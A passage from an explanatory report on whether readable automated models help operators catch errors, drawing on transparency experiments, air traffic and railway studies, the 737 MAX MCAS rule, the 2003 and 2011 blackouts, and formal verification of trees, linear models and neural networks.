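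Each participant completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The high-transparency display showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each factor and how it had calculated each score, including adjustments for the conditions. When the advice was wrong, the Recommender had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. The high-transparency display then had a missing symbol or an incorrect number, so a careful participant could find the error.

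This is close to showing people a scorecard, because the display showed how the calculation used a few meaningful inputs. As in a control room, participants had to decide whether to follow advice, but they were students with one task and no alarms, so their situation was very different from that of operators on shift.

With high transparency, participants accepted correct advice more often, and this effect was large. But they were no better at rejecting incorrect advice. They made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the Recommender more.

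The researchers used two standard measures to separate judgement from a general tendency to agree. Let H be the proportion of correct advice that someone accepts and F the proportion of incorrect advice that they accept. If z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

High transparency raised d′ and lowered c. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A lower c means they are more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it is correct or not.

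An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose someone accepts 80% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice. With a transparent display, they accept 88% of correct advice and still 40% of incorrect advice. Their d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.43, and c falls from −0.29 to −0.46. If three-quarters of the advice is correct, their share of correct decisions rises from 75% to 81%, entirely because they accept correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

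That improvement matters because an operator who needlessly rejects a good switching plan may cause the overload it would have prevented. But calibrated trust also requires people to reject wrong advice, and Rudin's argument for readable models relies heavily on a person seeing a mistake in the reasoning and overruling the model. These students could see the reasoning and had a small financial incentive to look for mistakes, yet they rejected no more of the wrong advice.

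Their behaviour may depend on how often the advice is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped them reject incorrect advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. Tatasciore and colleagues report a suggestion that people examined the display less closely when they expected the advice to be right. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of why people skip checks.

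Tatasciore and colleagues also told some participants how confident the Recommender was in each piece of advice. Its advice was right 90% of the time when it was "highly" confident and 60% of the time when it was "somewhat" confident. When confidence was lower, people rejected more of both the incorrect and the correct advice. Overall, they did no better than people who were not told the confidence level. Lower confidence also did not lead people to make better use of the high-transparency display.

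Another option is to let people decide how much they see. After the apartment-price experiments, the researchers suggested hiding a model's internals until someone asked for them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, tested something similar with novices and advice that was right 80% of the time. Letting people choose the level of transparency did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed level did. But the study failed to reproduce the benefits of fixed transparency that the group had found before, and the researchers could not rule out that offering the choice in the same experiment had caused this. They suggested people may ask for more information when the advice is less reliable, which would make the option more useful for weaker systems.

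### Ship navigators

Navigators have less time to read when another ship is approaching. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes how designers might show a navigator what an autonomous collision-avoidance system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The designers analysed the navigator's task and then developed displays for realistic traffic situations.

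In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested transparency by asking 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They measured the navigators' situation awareness, workload and performance. The study is more relevant to infrastructure than experiments with students because its participants knew the work.

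Tatasciore and colleagues cite it, along with the nuclear experiments and studies of soldiers and drivers, as evidence that transparency generally improves experts' performance in realistic tasks. They also warn designers to take care when decisions are urgent, as in nautical navigation. Reading a system's reasons may help a navigator understand it better but leave less time to turn the ship.

The experiment can show how well navigators understood the system from its display, but a navigator on watch also has to decide whether to let the system continue, and is responsible for what happens if it makes a wrong turn.

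### Hawk and Falcon

In the studies so far, people used the same automation with different displays. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, instead gave air traffic controllers two kinds of agent. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon searches for the best plan. Both issue clearances, which are instructions to an aircraft to change its height or heading. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports what the controllers thought of the two agents.

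Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. For each aircraft, the display highlighted the others that the agent treated as relevant because they could come too close. It also listed the agent's recent clearances. Hawk chooses only the next clearance, so controllers had to infer from this list whether its clearances followed anything like a plan. Falcon plans for an aircraft and all the relevant ones together, and the display showed these plans as lines on the map.

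The controllers thought aloud as they watched both agents in a simulated sector. They found Hawk's behaviour easier to interpret. One controller valued seeing Falcon's whole plan, including its planned actions for other flights, but said that "it is a lot to interpret". This supports the claim that people find simple rules easier to follow than an optimiser.

Although Hawk's rules were simple, the controllers could not always understand its actions. For example, it kept giving headings to one aircraft that they thought should have gone back to its own navigation. They described this as "over controlling". They might have learned the reason by reading Hawk's rules, but the rules weren't on the display.

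In another case, the display did help the controllers find a fault. It showed that Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which means the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged from experience that Hawk was too cautious. An engineer could use a comment like this to improve the rule.

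Hawk's simplicity also has a disadvantage, because it doesn't plan beyond the next clearance and so can't show a controller what it will do later. Falcon's plans are harder to interpret, but they let a controller object to a manoeuvre before it begins. A utility choosing between a short rule list and an optimiser could face the same trade-off between an agent whose present action is easy to follow and one whose future actions are visible.

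The controllers' trust depended on how competent they thought the agents were. One controller described becoming increasingly negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if it doesn't control traffic as they think it should. They argue that transparency lets controllers decide *whether* to trust an agent, and Rudin takes the same view of readable models.

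It may be sensible for controllers to judge an agent by their professional standards, which contain much knowledge about what can go wrong. But an agent could find a good solution that no controller would choose, and controllers who judged it by their own habits would wrongly distrust it. The study didn't compare the controllers' trust with how well the agents performed, so it can't show whether that trust was well calibrated.

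Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their evidence consists of comments, and they don't report how many controllers took part. The controllers watched the agents but did not have to accept or reject clearances during a busy shift. Hawk and Falcon differed in complexity, in what they did and in what their displays showed, so it is hard to tell which difference made Hawk easier to interpret.

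Of these studies, the one by Procter and colleagues comes closest to comparing a readable model with an opaque one, but they don't describe either agent as having learned from data, and an optimiser is not necessarily a black box. None of the studies gave professionals a readable learned model and an opaque learned model for the same task and counted how many mistakes the professionals caught. A utility or air traffic service could run that experiment in an existing simulator, with the same display for both models except for the part that shows the reasoning.

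If trust depends on competence, testing an agent against professional standards may matter as much as explaining it. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues published a paper in 2026 on testing the same agents with people in the loop under a regulated assessment framework. The project's researchers have also continued to work on transparency, and Procter and colleagues think complex agents such as Falcon will need better visualisations.

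### Railway signallers

The best evidence that understanding matters to working professionals comes from British railways. Automatic Route Setting has controlled parts of the network for decades. It sets each train's route from the timetable and prioritises trains when some are late. Signallers supervise it and rarely switch it off completely, but they often set a route themselves before it can, or disable it on one section of track.

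Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes each. They recorded how much time each signaller spent monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated. They compared these times with the signallers' answers to a questionnaire about trust, which covered topics such as the system's reliability and competence and how well signallers could understand and predict it.

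Signallers worked very differently even when conditions at their workstations were similar. Those who intervened more often also differed in some aspects of trust from those who intervened less often. Understanding was the strongest factor in these signallers' trust, whereas laboratory studies had usually found that reliability and competence mattered most.

This supports the second and fourth steps of the argument for readable models more directly than most laboratory work, because the signallers used a real system they knew well. It may also explain some of the difference between the signallers and the air traffic controllers. Signalling automation has to be highly reliable before anyone installs it. If all signallers regard it as reliable, reliability can't explain why some trust it more than others. Hawk and Falcon were still in development and made mistakes, so the controllers had plenty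 of reason to judge their competence.

But the signallers had gained their understanding from experience, not from a transparent display, because the system doesn't indicate which route it will set next. A readable model might help new signallers learn faster, though the study didn't test this. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson's *Impact of automation* describes an experiment comparing three levels of automation in signalling, but these levels differed in how much work the system did, not in whether people could read its decisions.

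The study was observational, so it can't show that better understanding caused greater trust. Signallers who liked the system may have made more effort to learn how it worked. The questionnaire also measured how well signallers thought they understood the system, which may differ from how well they could predict what it would do when the timetable was badly disrupted.

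## Simple automation that its operators misunderstood

The British signallers had years to learn how their automation behaved. Pilots and grid operators have sometimes misunderstood automation that was just as simple. None of the resulting accidents involved machine learning. Engineers had written the logic by hand, and the rules that mattered fit in a few lines, so they were about as readable as a short decision tree. If readable logic were enough for people to catch a system's mistakes, someone should have been able to prevent these accidents.

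### The rule in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered an automatic function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at large angles. Boeing added MCAS to make it handle like the older models.

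KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), published by Indonesia's transport safety agency, describes the logic in detail. MCAS used the angle of attack, the position of the flaps, the speed, the rate at which the nose was rising or falling, and whether the aircraft was in the air. It controlled the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. Slightly simplified, the rule was:

- If the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is above a threshold that depends on speed, move the stabiliser to push the nose down.
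- If the angle then falls below a second threshold, move the stabiliser back.
- If a pilot uses the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, stop. If the angle is still too large five seconds later, start again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor is stuck on a high reading, the first line applies as soon as the pilots retract the flaps. The second line never applies because the reading never falls. Under the third, MCAS pushes the nose down again five seconds after each correction the pilots make.

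MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full movement took about nine seconds. If a pilot reverses only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is three degrees out of position after three rounds, and the pilot has to pull much harder on the control column to keep the nose up. Near the end of the Lion Air flight, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force and the aircraft was still descending.

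### What the pilots saw

The Lion Air pilots received plenty of warnings, but none about MCAS. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Messages then indicated that the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Yet the instruments showed the aircraft flying fairly level and fast, which did not fit a stall.

The pilots could have seen that the stabiliser was moving, because its movement turns two large wheels in the cockpit. But an older function, Speed Trim, also moves the stabiliser automatically, so they could not tell from the wheels which function was responsible. The flight manuals and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS.

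Experience with earlier 737s could also mislead pilots. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. On the 737 MAX, Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back.

Another message, "AOA DISAGREE", should have appeared when the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. On this flight they differed by about 21 degrees. But because of a software error, the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

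### Why MCAS stayed in the background

Boeing deliberately drew little attention to MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing considered a warning light in 2012 but dropped it. Pilots would have learned from the light that MCAS existed. However, it would not have warned them of the fault that caused the crashes, because it would have shown only that MCAS had failed to activate.

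In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might have a "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim. One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

On 30 March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised its maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA, the American aviation regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

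Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence, but criticises how Boeing described it. An international review cited by the committee found that separate groups at the FAA had received the information in fragments, which made it hard for any of them to see the implications. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

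Designers can have good reasons to keep automation in the background. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. They also warn that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. They treat the MAX as a warning against hiding or showing automation without realistic tests, and suggest that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had used several sensors.

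### Engineers who could read the rule

Boeing's engineers could read MCAS's logic, but not all of them understood it. The House Committee reports that in June 2016 one employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Days later, another engineer correctly predicted that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue. The project's chief engineer approved the design without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

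Boeing's safety analysis also had gaps. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees, but not one of 2.5 degrees or a faulty sensor. Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation, but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement. Boeing also classified unwanted activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the rules did not require a more detailed analysis of what could cause it.

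The analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. Boeing already had evidence that delay was dangerous, because in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic".

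This is a problem for the argument that engineers can find faults by reading a model. An engineer can find the danger by reading the three lines above, but only by asking what happens when the sensor fails and the pilot corrects too little. People at Boeing asked about each part of that question, but they never combined the answers into a correct assessment of the risk.

### The crew that landed safely

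Another Lion Air crew, who also didn't know about MCAS, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain then used two switches to cut all electric power to the stabiliser. He turned the power back on while working through a checklist, but the nose dropped, so he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

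These pilots found the remedy without knowing the rule, so understanding automation is not always necessary for controlling it. But they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and their lack of understanding had consequences later. The captain reported the instrument disagreement and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the moving stabiliser, which KNKT attributes to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were related. The maintenance engineer followed a procedure for the instrument problem that could not have found the faulty sensor, and released the aircraft for its final flight.

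### Mode confusion and lost skill

Pilots can also misunderstand automation they have been told about. *Mode confusion* occurs when people think a system is in one mode but it is in another. Sarter and Woods's *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) argues that this becomes more likely as automation gains modes and switches between them without a direct command. Each mode may follow a simple rule, but the pilot still needs to know which mode is active. In an earlier simulator study, Sarter and Woods found that experienced airline pilots had gaps in their understanding of the flight computer, which showed mainly in unusual situations.

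MCAS was an unusual case because the pilots had no mode to select or look up. But retracting the flaps allowed MCAS to start, so a routine action by the pilots also changed what the automation could do. A readable model in a control room could cause similar confusion if it used one set of rules in normal operation and another in an emergency. Operators would need to be able to read both sets and see which one was active.

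Bainbridge argued more generally in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when automation takes over routine work, operators get less practice and may become less skilled. Designers still expect them to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than usual. She also argued that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster and with more information than a person can. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

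That argument is awkward for advocates of readable models, because the easiest models to specify are also the easiest to leave running unattended. The Lion Air pilots were flying by hand, so they were not simply out of practice at supervising an autopilot. But Boeing expected pilots to remember the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser from their training on earlier 737s, and KNKT notes that their MAX training did not cover it again.

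### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) begins its account in Ohio, where FirstEnergy lost its control-room alarms shortly after 2 p.m. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and went out of service, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their power shifted onto other lines.

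Protective relays then spread the failure. A relay is a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. Many relays on high-voltage lines estimate

Z = V / I

where V is the voltage and I is the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z becomes small. If it stays below a setting for long enough, the relay disconnects the line. Real relays also take account of the timing between voltage and current, but the principle is the same.

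An overloaded line can look like a distant short circuit to a relay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relay disconnects its line when Z, the voltage divided by the current, is below 80 ohms. At 199,000 volts and 1,500 amps, Z is about 133 ohms. If the voltage falls to 179,000 volts and the current rises to 2,400 amps, Z is about 75 ohms and the relay disconnects the line, even though there is no short circuit.

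This happened on the Sammis–Star line in Ohio just before 4:06 p.m. The relay was a backup, set to detect faults well beyond its own line in case another relay failed. It worked as set. The line's power moved to other lines, more relays did the same, and the cascade was largely over within about seven minutes.

Protection engineers knew the rule, which was a sensible way to detect short circuits, but they had not adequately considered what many such relays would do together on an overloaded grid with low voltage. The task force concluded that operators might have prevented the blackout by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed. That would have given them a better chance of stopping the blackout than knowing the rule. But to see the need to disconnect customers, they had to know which lines were out, and their alarms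 weren't working.

### The 2011 blackout

A similar failure on 8 September 2011 cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico. Staff of the federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC investigated it in *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012) and found that it began when a technician's mistake at a substation led to the loss of one major line. Operators are supposed to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line, but eleven minutes later much of the region was without power.

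When the line failed, its power moved to smaller networks nearby. In less than a minute, relays disconnected two overloaded transformers in California's Coachella Valley. The investigators found that some owners had set these relays only slightly above the transformers' emergency rating, which left operators too little time to reduce the load.

Another automatic scheme then disconnected generators to protect a particular line, which increased the flow on the remaining route into San Diego. A scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant cut that route when its current exceeded 8,000 amps. This rule was a single comparison that anyone could read. The cut removed San Diego's last connection to the rest of the grid. The city soon lost power, and both of the plant's reactors shut down.

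The owners of these schemes knew how they worked, but the investigators found that the organisations responsible for the grid had not adequately studied or coordinated the schemes' effects. Many operators also had a limited view of neighbouring networks, so someone in San Diego could understand the 8,000-amp rule and still not know that events in the Coachella Valley were about to trigger it.

| | Who knew the logic | Who had studied its effects | What operators could see |
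|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing engineers, and FAA staff in part | Boeing, but without simulating a faulty sensor | Moving trim wheels and conflicting warnings |
| 2003 blackout | Protection engineers | Engineers, mainly for short circuits | In FirstEnergy's control room, no working alarms |
| 2011 blackout | The owners of each scheme | Nobody adequately, for the schemes together | Mostly their own part of the grid |

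### Would more transparency have helped?

Advocates of readable models can reply that these accidents are a reason for more transparency, because nobody had shown the pilots the rule and the grid operators couldn't see enough of the system. How far this is true depends on what went wrong in each case.

The reply is convincing where the problem was that nobody had disclosed the logic. Pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising it. The missing "AOA DISAGREE" message might have helped even more, though Boeing's procedure for it required no action from the pilots. KNKT thinks the crew that landed safely would probably have reported the message, and that the maintenance procedure for it would have found the faulty sensor. The message would have reported the state of the equipment, which a system can do whether or not its logic is readable.

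Disclosure did not remove the danger, though. On 10 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a message with technical details about MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months later. A message to airlines is a poor substitute for training, so this is only weak evidence about what well-informed pilots could have done. Boeing later updated its manuals and training, but it also changed the system. It announced in 2019 that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a faulty reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not overcome it with the control column. With the two sensors disagreeing by 21 degrees, the first of these changes would have kept MCAS off whether or not the pilots knew it existed.

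The main difficulty in the blackouts was that nobody had foreseen how simple rules would interact. Transparency would help only if organisations shared their settings and someone studied them together. Ten protection schemes that can each act or not act have 1,024 possible combinations, even ignoring the order in which they act. Engineers can't tell which combinations the grid can reach by reading each rule separately. They need to simulate the grid, and readable rules make the simulation easier to build.

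Transparency helps least when there is no time to reason. The relays in 2003 acted within seconds, so an explanation on the display would have come too late. The Lion Air flight lasted about thirteen minutes, but the pilots spent that time flying the aircraft, searching for a checklist and answering air traffic control. More information on the screen could also have been distracting, as it may have been for nuclear crews in the simulator. Pilots and operators would have to learn the rule beforehand, and designers could give them more time, for example by leaving a wider margin between a transformer's rating and its relay's setting.

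Simple automation can act faster than people and still be safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. It uses no machine learning and always makes the same manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up sharply. Hobbs and Li report that it has been credited with saving 13 pilots, and list an understandable response among its design principles. But the designers also made it check its own hardware and software and wait until after a human pilot would have acted, and they ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions. The case supports understandable automation, but it doesn't show how much of the system's success came from pilots understanding it.

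### Reconstructing the accidents

Investigators benefited more clearly from readable logic. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which operators need to rely on automation appropriately, from traceability, which lets owners and regulators find out why it failed. Traceability was good in all three accidents. KNKT could compare the MCAS rule with the flight recorder's data on the sensors, flaps and stabiliser to explain why MCAS started after the pilots retracted the flaps and started again after they used the trim switches.

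The 2003 investigators could similarly use the voltage and current on the Sammis–Star line to show that the relay had responded to an overload. As a result, NERC told companies to check that such relays would not disconnect a line carrying 150% of its emergency rating, even with the voltage down to 85% of normal. Investigators could also rerun a neural network on recorded inputs and reproduce its output, but they would find it harder to work out which setting to change.

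Readable logic is of little use to an investigator without good records. In 2003 the clocks on many recorders were not synchronised, so putting thousands of events in order took a great deal of work, and the task force recommended synchronised recorders. The logic also doesn't explain what people did. Shortly before the Lion Air crash, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning that he had been using the trim switches constantly to keep the nose up, and KNKT could not determine why.

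## Verifying a transparent model by proof and by testing

Boeing's engineers could read the MCAS rule, but they did not systematically check what it would do with a faulty sensor. Verifying a model extends such a check to every input in a range. The engineer either proves that the model meets a requirement for all of them or finds a counterexample. Short decision trees and linear models are very easy to verify, but engineers can now verify some neural networks too, so it is less clear how much of this advantage comes from readability.

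### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of a decision tree covers the region of cases that reach it. If every question compares one input with a threshold, the region is a box with limits on each input. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every possible case. An engineer who has checked every box has therefore checked all of the infinitely many cases.

Suppose the transformer tree must never recommend keeping the load when the oil is above 105 °C. This limit is invented, like the tree's thresholds.

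| Leaf | Load | Oil | Expected overload | Output | Can oil exceed 105 °C? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% or less | any | any | keep | yes | fails |
| 2 | above 100% | above 95 °C | any | transfer | yes | met |
| 3 | above 100% | 95 °C or less | more than 2 hours | transfer | no | met |
| 4 | above 100% | 95 °C or less | 2 hours or less | keep | no | met |

The first leaf fails because the tree checks the oil temperature only when the transformer is overloaded. This usually does no harm, since a transformer within its rating normally stays cool. But if a cooling pump fails, the oil could reach 110 °C at 90% load, and the tree would still recommend keeping the load. The tree passes the earlier requirement about hot oil, which applied only to overloads, so an engineer who had checked only that requirement could truthfully have called the tree verified.

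The engineer can repair the tree by adding one question at the top, so that it recommends a transfer whenever the oil is above 105 °C. The other four leaves now receive only cases with cooler oil, so none of them can break the requirement. The engineer can also show that the new tree's recommendations differ from the old tree's only when the oil is above 105 °C and the load is at or below 100%.

A computer can do the same for a much larger tree. For each leaf with a forbidden output, it compares the leaf's range for each input with the range in the requirement. If the two ranges overlap for every input, the leaf contains a violation. A tree with 1,024 leaves and 20 inputs needs at most about 20,000 such comparisons, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Nobody could keep track of a tree that size in their head, so a model can be easy to verify without being readable.

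Verification is no longer this easy when a model combines many trees. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have up to 64¹⁰ combinations of leaves, or about a billion billion. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but the engineer still needs a more efficient method than checking every one.

The computer's check doesn't account for how transformers behave, so some of the violations it finds may be physically impossible. An engineer has to decide which ones matter. One who forgot about cooling faults might wrongly dismiss hot oil at 90% load as impossible.

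The proof also applies to the tree as written, but the programmer who coded it may have typed "at least 95" instead of "above 95". Testing can catch this error. For the original tree, an engineer could run ten cases, one for each of the four leaves and one on either side of each of the three thresholds, using values exactly at the thresholds where possible.

### Bounding a linear score

A linear model has no leaves, but an engineer can calculate the highest score it can give over a range of inputs. If input i has weight wᵢ and lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and b is the intercept (the constant in the formula), then

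highest score = b + Σᵢ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

An input with a positive weight contributes most at its upper limit, and one with a negative weight contributes most at its lower limit. Suppose that another invented model recommends a transfer when the following score is above zero:

score = 0.5 × load + oil − 5 × fans − 120

Load is in per cent, oil is in °C, and fans is the number of cooling fans running, from 0 to 4. The company wants no needless transfers when load is between 0 and 80% and oil is between 0 and 70 °C. The score in that range is highest at 80% load and 70 °C with no fans running, where it is 40 + 70 + 0 − 120 = −10, so the model never recommends a transfer there.

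To prove that a score stays high enough, the engineer takes the smaller product for each input. With oil between 105 and 140 °C and load between 0 and 150%, the lowest score is 0 + 105 − 20 − 120 = −35, so this model also fails the 105 °C requirement. For example, with oil at 106 °C, load at 60% and four fans running, the score is −4 and the model does not recommend a transfer. At the same oil temperature, it recommends one if the load is 90% and the fans have failed, because the score is then 31.

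The bound is exact if the inputs can vary independently, but may be too cautious otherwise. Raising the upper limit for oil temperature to 85 °C in the first calculation gives a highest score of 5, but only with no fans running. If at least two fans always run when the oil is above 75 °C, the true maximum is −5. An engineer who adds this condition to the proof must be sure that the fans never fail to start.

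The calculation takes one step per input, so a computer could bound the output of New York's feeder model, which has about 300 inputs, almost as easily as that of a scorecard. For an additive model, the engineer uses the highest point of each curve within the range instead of the larger product.

### How hard the questions are

These examples are easy, but there are also general results about how the difficulty grows with model size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if answering questions about it takes less computation. The paper covers models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

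| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these known inputs settle the output? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs settle the output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown inputs give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

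"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check proposed evidence for a "yes" answer, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe there isn't one. The same is true of a coNP-complete question, except that the evidence is for a "no" answer, which a single exception proves. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete questions are harder still.

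The first question in the table is a form of verification. If "oil above 105 °C" is one of the yes-or-no inputs, asking whether it guarantees a transfer means asking whether it fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. This supports the view that trees and linear models, including large ones, are easier to verify than neural networks.

The table doesn't show whether trees or linear models are better overall, because each is easier to analyze for some questions. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles an output is hard for trees but easy for linear models, because a computer can rank the inputs by how much each supports the output and add them in that order until the output is settled. Counting is easy for trees and hard for linear models, though Barceló and colleagues also show that it is fast for linear models when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scorecard.

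They describe their measure as a formal stand-in for interpretability and do not claim that it captures human understanding. Their results concern the worst case, so a particular neural network may be easy to verify. Later papers extend this kind of analysis to other models. For example, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers additive models, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of models.

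### Conditions that make no difference

A path through a decision tree is an exact record of how the computer reached an output, but it may include conditions that did not affect the output. Suppose the transformer tree receives a load of 120%, oil at 80 °C and an expected overload of three hours. The path reads "load above 100%, oil at or below 95 °C, overload longer than 2 hours, transfer". The tree would still have recommended a transfer if the oil had been hotter, so the oil condition did not affect the output.

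This could mislead an operator, because the path lists cool oil as a reason to transfer load, although cool oil is normally a reason to keep it. An operator who knew that the oil sensor was broken might also reject the recommendation, even though no reading from that sensor could have changed it.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports unnecessary conditions in trees from textbooks, research papers and several learning programs. They also occur in trees that algorithms have made as small as possible for readability. In published examples of these smaller trees, between 55% and 75% of paths contained at least one unnecessary condition. One path had five conditions, two of which were enough to determine the output. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that the amount of redundancy varied widely between datasets.

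Better learning algorithms can't always prevent this. Suppose a plant has ten fault indicators and should raise an alarm if any of them is on. Any tree that does this correctly has to check the indicators one after another, so it contains a path where the first nine are off and the tenth is on, although the tenth alone is enough for an alarm. Izza and colleagues prove that the same happens with any number of indicators.

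Their remedy removes conditions one at a time. After each removal, the computer checks whether the remaining conditions allow the case to reach a leaf with a different output. If so, it puts the condition back. In the transformer example, removing the load condition would allow the first leaf, and removing the duration condition would allow the fourth. Both leaves keep the load, so both conditions stay. Removing the oil condition allows only leaves that transfer load, so the computer drops it. The shortened reason is "load above 100% and overload longer than 2 hours".

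Finding the smallest reason in a tree is NP-complete, but this method is fast because it only guarantees a reason from which nothing more can be removed, which may not be the smallest. For example, if condition A is enough alone, and B and C are enough together, a computer that removes A first will end up with B and C.

The argument depends on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to understand, which the paper doesn't test on people. The argument doesn't affect verification, because a leaf's box is correct whether or not all its limits matter, but it weakens the claim that a readable model is its own explanation. A control room would need to process the tree's path before showing an operator only the conditions that matter.

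### Proving things about neural networks

Verifying a neural network often starts with the same linear bound. Each node in a typical network calculates a linear score, then applies an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. An engineer can bound the scores in the first layer, use the results to limit the inputs to the second, and continue to the output.

These bounds are often too loose. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. One node outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same with −x, and the network adds the two. Each node can reach 1, so the bound on the sum is 2. But at most one node is above zero for any x, so the true maximum is 1. The engineer can prove this by treating positive and negative x as separate cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a network of this form.

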